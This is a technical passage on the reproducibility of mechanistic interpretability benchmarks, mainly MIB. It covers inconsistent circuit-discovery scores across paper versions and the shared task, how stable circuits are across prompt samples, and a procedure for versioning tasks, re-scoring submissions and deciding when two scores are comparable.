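In Mueller and colleagues' published results, NAP-IG has a higher average CPR than EAP with counterfactual ablation (1.07 to 1.01) across the six combinations of model and task that use multiple-choice questions. Applying the sigmoid reverses the order, with EAP at 0.730 and NAP-IG at 0.725. The leaderboard lets readers filter by task and recomputes both columns, so someone who selected only these tasks could report either method as better.

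A change of test set can also change which method ranks first. Arad and colleagues label their results as private-test scores, but their baseline rows repeat the values in Mueller and colleagues' main tables, which appear to come from the public set. On IOI in GPT-2, one ensemble entry has a CPR of 2.37 and seems to beat exact edge patching at 2.30. Mueller and colleagues' private-test value for exact edge patching is 2.39, which would put exact patching ahead of the ensemble.

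This also suggests a better explanation for why MIB's builders reported a CMD of 0.18 for EAP on the colour questions with Llama, while the shared task reported 0.09. The conference version of the MIB paper gives 0.09 in its main table and 0.12 for the private set. The shared task therefore probably copied a revised public score, so the difference came from the revision rather than from the test set.

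The largest gap between the two sets is still unexplained. On the harder ARC questions in Llama, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one, while its CMD is 0.22 on both. The other EAP variants also lose more than half their CPR. Each set has 586 questions, so sampling error is an unlikely cause. If the private questions were harder, CMD would probably have changed too. A fault in the signed ranking or in one of the CPR runs seems more likely.

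### Different samples, different circuits

Changing the discovery prompts can also change the circuit a method returns. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for the EAP family on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

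| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

These results don't show that rewording matters less than resampling. The rows cover different tasks, because the paraphrasing average leaves out subject-verb agreement, for which the circuits in one Llama model had errors of 0.73 or more. The gap between 0.56 and 0.79 may also reflect a difference in dataset size, since resampled and newly generated sets of the same size should produce about the same amount of sampling noise.

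The underlying edge scores vary widely across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues ablated GPT-2's edges exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify the strongest edges, but edges near the cut-off can easily swap ranks.

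Changing the method's settings had even larger effects in the instruction-tuned Llama. On the greater-than task, two circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared only three edges, for an index of 0.09, yet their errors were 0.20 and 0.19. Circuits with little overlap can thus perform about equally well. The lowest index, 0.07, came from two IOI circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge. It is weaker evidence because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect two failed circuits to match.

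In the same results, two settings returned identical six-edge circuits for IOI but different errors. The error was 0.69 when ablating with values from the counterfactual prompt and 0.82 when ablating with position-specific means. The change in ablation probably caused the difference.

Better estimates can reduce some of this variation. EAP-IG moves the input from the counterfactual to the clean prompt in small steps and averages the gradient over them with equal weight. CEAP, an alternative from Wu and colleagues, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. If an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 while the gradient is 2, then from 0.9 to 1.0 while the gradient is 0, EAP-IG gives it a score of 1.0. CEAP gives it 1.8, which is its effect along the path. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with comparable faithfulness.

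CEAP doesn't remove the differences between templates. The near-zero overlap between Wu and colleagues' two groups of subject-verb templates seems to conflict with the index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, probably because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of wordings, the average can be stable even though the model handles each wording differently. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have few non-zero weights. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so it isn't clear that these models had merged their template circuits.

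Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Large circuits pass a fixed threshold more easily. Two random circuits that each contain a share p of the edges have an expected index of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for circuits with 1% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them. Stability also doesn't show that a circuit passes other tests. All twelve circuits in *CircuitKIT* had an index of at least 0.80 across three random seeds, including the Gemma circuit that scored 0.24 under zero ablation.

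## Versioning prompts and scoring so that results stay comparable

Readers can compare two scores only if they know which harness produced each one. The usual solution is to give every task a version number and record everything that could affect a score for each version. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, open-source software for running language models on benchmarks, prints each task's version number beside its score. Interpretability benchmarks need a longer record than other benchmarks do because their harnesses also contain paired inputs, an ablation and a rule for building circuits.

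Each task should have its own version number. If the whole benchmark shared one, a fix to the ARC questions would make every IOI score look out of date.

### What the record contains

The table is a complete record for one IOI score. The settings mostly follow MIB's circuit track, but the identifiers, the date and the unpublished details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | IOI, version 3 |
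| Model | GPT-2 Small, weights revision e41b, 32-bit precision |
| Prompts | 1,000 private test prompts, stored as finished text, hash 9f2c |
| Data revision | Dataset commit 4d07, generator commit b81e, random seed 17 |
| Counterfactual mapping | Third name replaced by a new one, 1,000 fixed pairs, hash 51ea |
| Answers | Recipient's name against giver's name, each with a leading space, token list hash c330 |
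| Tokenizer | Revision e41b, one start-of-text marker, padding on the left |
| Prompt filter | None |
| Ablation | Every edge outside the circuit takes its counterfactual value, at all token positions |
| Circuit construction | Highest-ranked edges first, by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD |
| Circuit sizes | 1, 2 and 5 thousandths of the weighted edge count, then 1, 2 and 5 hundredths, then 1, 2 and 5 tenths, and the full model as 1 |
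| Metric | m is the recipient's logit minus the giver's, averaged over prompts before computing f |
| Areas | Trapezoidal rule; for CMD, the average of the distances from 1 at the two ends |
| Code | Harness commit 2ac9, library versions in a file with hash 77d0 |
| Judge | None |
| Submission | Repository commit 60bf, copied on 3 March 2026 |
| Stored output | m for every prompt and circuit, and f for every size and ranking |

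A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Even one extra space almost always produces a different hash, so two groups can compare hashes to confirm that they used identical prompts. The builder should hash the finished prompts rather than the template, because a change to the code that fills the template can change the text. For a private test set, the builder should add a secret string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise someone who guessed the private ARC questions could rebuild the file and check the guess against the published hash.

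The circuit construction field is easy to overlook. The shared task's harness took the top-ranked edges from any submission that contained edge scores. Mueller and colleagues found that this works badly for information flow routes (IFR), which scores an edge by how similar the vectors at its two ends are. IFR's scores for the edges entering any one component add up to 1, so an edge gets about 0.5 if it enters a component with two inputs and about 0.01 if it enters one with a hundred, even if the second component matters more. For IFR, they instead started from the model's output and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that connected to the circuit so far. Unless the harness used the same search, uploading IFR's raw scores would produce different circuits from those in the paper, and probably a worse result.

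The record should also include units. BlackboxNLP listed the size limits as percentages, so its second limit, 0.2, means 0.2% of the edges. The April 2025 text of the MIB paper gives the second limit for uploaded circuits as a proportion of 0.2, or 20%, although its list of sizes has 0.002. A participant who followed the misprint would upload a circuit 100 times too large. The effect on CPR would be small, since raising f from 0 to 1 at that size adds only 0.002, but the same mistake at a larger size would matter more.

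If the harness uses a judge model, the builder should record its exact version, its full prompt, the order of the answer options, the sampling settings and the judge's raw answers. If a company retires a hosted judge, nobody can repeat the scoring. Before that happens, the builder should run the old judge and its replacement on the same stored explanations and publish both sets of scores.

### When to raise the version number

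Any change that can alter a score requires a new version, even if no scores changed in testing. A builder who runs ten stored submissions and sees no difference has tested only those ten, and the next submission may contain a case that the change affects. Changes to the documentation don't require a new version.

| Change | New version? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the carry rule for addition | Yes | The expected answer changes for some pairs |
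| Cut a test set from 10,000 prompts to 1,000 | Yes | The score averages over different prompts |
| Reject unknown edge names instead of skipping them | Yes | A misspelled submission no longer gets a score |
| Update the tokenizer library | Yes | It may add a marker or split a word differently |
| Run prompts in larger batches | Yes, unless the logits are identical | Rounding can swap two edges near a cut-off or flip a close answer |
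| Add a model to an existing task | Only for the average | Old scores stay valid, but the average covers different columns |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the leaderboard page | No | The scoring code doesn't read the page |

A test can enforce most of these rules. The builder stores a few small submissions with their outputs, and the test reruns them whenever someone changes the code. If any output changes, the test blocks the release until someone raises the version number. The test can't detect changes that affect only unusual submissions, so someone should still read each change and decide whether it could affect a score.

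A changed task sometimes needs a new name instead of a new version number. Mueller and colleagues made variants of the colour questions with two to ten choices. Guessing gets 25% right with four choices and 10% with ten, so labelling those two variants as versions 1 and 2 of the same task would wrongly suggest that the second replaces the first.

### Running stored submissions again

MIB's circuit submissions are edge scores or finished circuits, so the harness can score them again after a fix without repeating the search that found them. Re-scoring has six steps.

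1. Copy every submission and record its revision.
2. Run the old version of the harness and check that it reproduces the published scores.
3. Write down which tasks the fix should affect.
4. Apply the fix by itself and run every submission, including the baselines and the random circuits.
5. Check that scores on all other tasks stayed the same.
6. Publish the old and new scores together, and mark any submission that would not run.

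The first step is to copy the submitted files. Participants in the shared task kept them in their own online repositories and, according to Arad and colleagues, gave the leaderboard a link and a method name. Owners can edit or delete their repositories, so unless the organisers kept copies, a later run might score different circuits under the same name.

The second step is also easy to skip. If the old harness no longer reproduces the old scores, something besides the planned fix has changed, perhaps a library or the model's weights. Anyone comparing the published scores with the new ones would then attribute the effects of both changes to the fix.

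Re-scoring takes little compute compared with circuit discovery. An edge-score submission that covers all eleven combinations of model and task in MIB's circuit tables is scored on 9,112 test prompts, counting a prompt once for each model. With nine circuit sizes and two rankings, scoring takes about 164,000 circuit runs, plus the ordinary runs that supply m(full), m(empty) and the counterfactual activations. Discovery can take much longer, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week.

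Edge scores remain usable after more kinds of change than finished circuits do. If the builder adds a circuit size of 0.75 or changes the ranking rule, the harness can cut new circuits from the same edge scores. It can't do this from nine finished circuits, because they contain no ranking. Submissions to the causal variable track are the hardest to rerun because they can include participants' own Python code, which may stop working when a library changes. The builder should keep the whole software environment for these submissions.

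Some fixes also make the stored submission out of date. Suppose a participant trained a featurizer to find the carry, using a rule that gave the wrong carry for 17 + 23. After the builder corrects the rule, re-scoring measures the old featurizer against the right answers, but the same method might do better if the participant retrained the featurizer. The same applies to a circuit if the builder changes the counterfactuals, because methods such as EAP use them to choose edges.

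| What the fix changes | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Test answers, averaging or the calculation of areas | The scoring code on stored submissions |
| Circuit sizes or the ranking rule | The scoring code, for submissions with edge scores |
| Test prompts only | The scoring code on stored submissions |
| Training prompts, counterfactuals or the algorithm that defines a variable | The discovery or training method |

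If the builder stored m for every prompt, some fixes don't require rerunning the model. For example, the builder can change from a mean of ratios to a ratio of means by recalculating from the stored values.

### How MIB's published scores changed

MIB's history shows how hard it is to explain a change in scores without such records. The shared task's baseline scores appear to come from the June 2025 conference version of the MIB paper, and many differ from those in the April text. The next table compares the two sets of CPR scores.

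| Task | Public test prompts, April | Public test prompts, shared task | Largest shift, EAP-IG-inputs | Largest shift, any other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic | 4,920 addition, 2,484 subtraction | 1,000 of each | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Colour questions | 50 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| ARC | 1,188 easy, 586 harder | 1,188 easy, 586 harder | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The smaller test sets can't explain most of this. Arithmetic lost more than half of its test prompts and its scores barely moved, while the colour questions kept the same number and changed the most. Replacing the 50 colour questions with 50 similar ones is also an unlikely cause. The April text reports scores on two different sets of 50, one public and one private, and the two scores never differ by more than 0.06 for any method in this comparison. A shift of 0.55 therefore probably came from something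 else that a version record would have identified, such as a change to the discovery prompts, the counterfactuals or the code, or a new run of the methods.

On IOI, the cause is harder to guess. The score for EAP with counterfactual ablation changed by at most 0.02 in any of the four models, so the scoring code probably still worked in much the same way. If only EAP-IG-inputs was rerun, that would explain why only its score changed much. But its score also depends on the prompts more than most methods' scores do, so different prompts might explain the change too. In the April text, its Gemma-2 score was 3.70 on the public set and 3.40 on the private one.

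One pair of changes looks like a clerical error. EAP with mean ablation had a CPR of 0.14 on the colour questions in Gemma-2 and 0.34 in Llama-3.1. In the shared task's table, the values are 0.33 and 0.13, close to what swapping the two columns would give. This could be a coincidence, and the numbers alone can't show which table would be wrong. Rerunning the stored edge scores on either model would settle it.

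Scores also changed in the causal variable track. For the carry variable in Llama-3.1, the average score of a method that selects principal components fell from 47% in an earlier version of the MIB paper to 37% in the shared task's table. The score for DAS, which learns its features from the addition algorithm, rose from 52% to 54%. Sampling error with 1,000 prompts is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so it can't explain the ten-point fall. The baseline results for the colour questions and RAVEL are the same in both sources.

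Some numbers are inconsistent even within the April text. The main CPR table gives IFR 0.96 on arithmetic, averaged over addition and subtraction. A separate table gives it 0.91 for addition and 0.88 for subtraction, which can't average to 0.96. That table's caption says that EAP-IG-activations gets significantly different CPR scores on the two operations, but the table lists 0.97 for both. The caption and the table probably come from different runs. Readers can find such mismatches, but they can't tell which number is current.

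A score can also end up under the wrong task. IPE, a shared-task entry that scores whole paths through the model, has three CPR values and three CMD values. The third CPR value, 0.45, is under colour questions in Qwen-2.5, while the third CMD value, 0.54, is under arithmetic in Llama-3.1. One of them is probably in the wrong column. They add up to 0.99, close to the 0.999 expected from a single curve that never rises above 1, which makes it more likely that they describe the same task. If each score were recorded with its task and model, readers wouldn't have to infer this.

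### What the leaderboard's change log establishes

The code listing of mib-bench shows the latest commit message for each of seven files and folders. Two describe the fixes already mentioned, to ARC submissions and to variable names. The others include "debug", "code cleanup" and "leaderboard update". Readers can't tell from any of the seven messages whether a score changed. The "debug" commit, for example, could have added a print statement or introduced a new formula.

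The ARC fix is in the folder named "submission", so it may have changed which uploads the leaderboard accepted rather than how it scored them. One possible problem is folder names. BlackboxNLP asked participants to put an underscore between task and model, as in "arc-easy_llama3", but MIB's public data uses names such as "arc_challenge", which already contain one. A program that split "arc_easy_llama3" at the first underscore would read the task name as "arc". If the fix addressed something like this, it would have made some rejected entries valid without changing existing scores.

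Either way, the published competition results were probably affected very little. Of the shared-task entries that Arad and colleagues list, only the bootstrapping entry has an ARC score, and that score covers only Gemma-2 on the easier questions. The ARC baselines didn't change between the April text and the shared task.

Neither Mueller and colleagues nor Arad and colleagues mention a version number when describing the leaderboard. The columns they describe hold each task's scores and the two averages. Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "living benchmark" and intend to extend it, so entries from different dates will share a table. A version column would be a small addition that lets readers filter out scores from older harnesses.

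### Reporting old and new scores

The clearest way to report a revision is to keep the old score beside the new one. The published CPR values for the colour questions in Llama-3.1 are a good example, although they did not come from a controlled re-scoring.

| Method | April text | Shared task | Shift | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.96 | 1.87 | −0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| NAP | 1.36 | 1.69 | +0.33 | 2 | 2 |
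| EAP-IG-activations | 1.34 | 0.79 | −0.55 | 3 | 5 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.09 | 1.05 | −0.04 | 4 | 3 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.77 | 1.00 | +0.23 | 5 | 4 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.34 | 0.13 | −0.21 | 6 | 6 |

Running only a few methods under both versions and applying the average shift to the rest would save work but barely correct the scores here. The April scores differ from the later ones by an average of 0.24, ignoring sign. The average shift is −0.055, and subtracting 0.055 from every April score reduces that difference only to 0.23, because some scores rose and others fell. Subtracting the same number from every score also can't reproduce the new ranking, because it leaves the order of the methods unchanged.

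A fix changes methods' scores by different amounts because it affects only some prompts or components, and circuits depend on those to different degrees. In the earlier two-template example, a key that was wrong on half of template B's prompts raised the score of a circuit that worked only on template A from 0.50 to 1.00. A circuit with m = 2 on both templates would score 0.50 under either key, so correcting the key would lower the first circuit's score by 0.50 and leave the second's unchanged.

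A constant correction is safe only if the change adds the same amount to every possible score. Even leaving out the strip between sizes 0.5 and 1 can change different methods' scores by different amounts, because the strip's area depends on each method's f at size 0.5. Correcting for it requires the stored values of f.

If a submission can't be rerun, the leaderboard should keep its old score with the old version number and leave the new version's column empty, because an estimated score there would look like a measured one.

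### Deciding whether two scores are comparable

A reader with two published scores can work through these questions in order.

1. Do both scores use the same model, task, metric and set of columns? If not, they are not comparable, though any columns they share might be.
2. Do both have version records? If so, and every field that can affect a score matches, they are comparable. If there are no records, go to question 4.
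3. Does the difference affect only the scoring or the test prompts? If so, and both submissions still exist, they are comparable after re-scoring. If it affects material that the methods used for discovery or training, someone has to run the methods again.
4. Do the same baseline methods appear beside both scores? If several different baselines agree to within rounding, the scores are probably comparable. If the baselines disagree, the scores need re-scoring, and without the submissions they are not comparable.

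The fourth question matters most for existing results, which rarely have full records. Several baselines are needed because a change can have no effect on one method's score and a large effect on another's, as on IOI. Agreement is still weaker evidence than a matching record, because a change might affect only the new method.

The answers to the same questions differ between pairs of MIB scores. The bootstrapping entry's scores come from the shared task, and the two EAP-IG-activations scores come from the April text.

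| Scores | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping entry, 1.63, and EAP-IG-activations, 1.70, on easier ARC questions in Gemma-2 | Probably comparable | The baselines match, and public and private scores differ by at most 0.01 |
| Bootstrapping entry, 1.22, and EAP-IG-activations, 1.34, on colour questions in Llama-3.1 | Comparable after re-scoring | The baselines moved by up to 0.55 |
| Hybrid ensemble's average CPR, 1.83, and bootstrapping entry's average CPR, 1.74 | Not comparable | The first covers three columns and the second covers nine |
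| Wang and colleagues' 87% and any CPR on IOI | Not comparable | One is a ratio for a single circuit and the other is an area over ten sizes |

In the second row, the decision changes which method looks better. The bootstrapping entry scores below the baseline's April score of 1.34 but above the 0.79 that the shared task reports for the same baseline. In the third row, the two averages become comparable when restricted to the three columns that both entries cover. The hybrid ensemble then averages 1.83 and the bootstrapping entry 1.55, a much wider gap than the one between their leaderboard averages.
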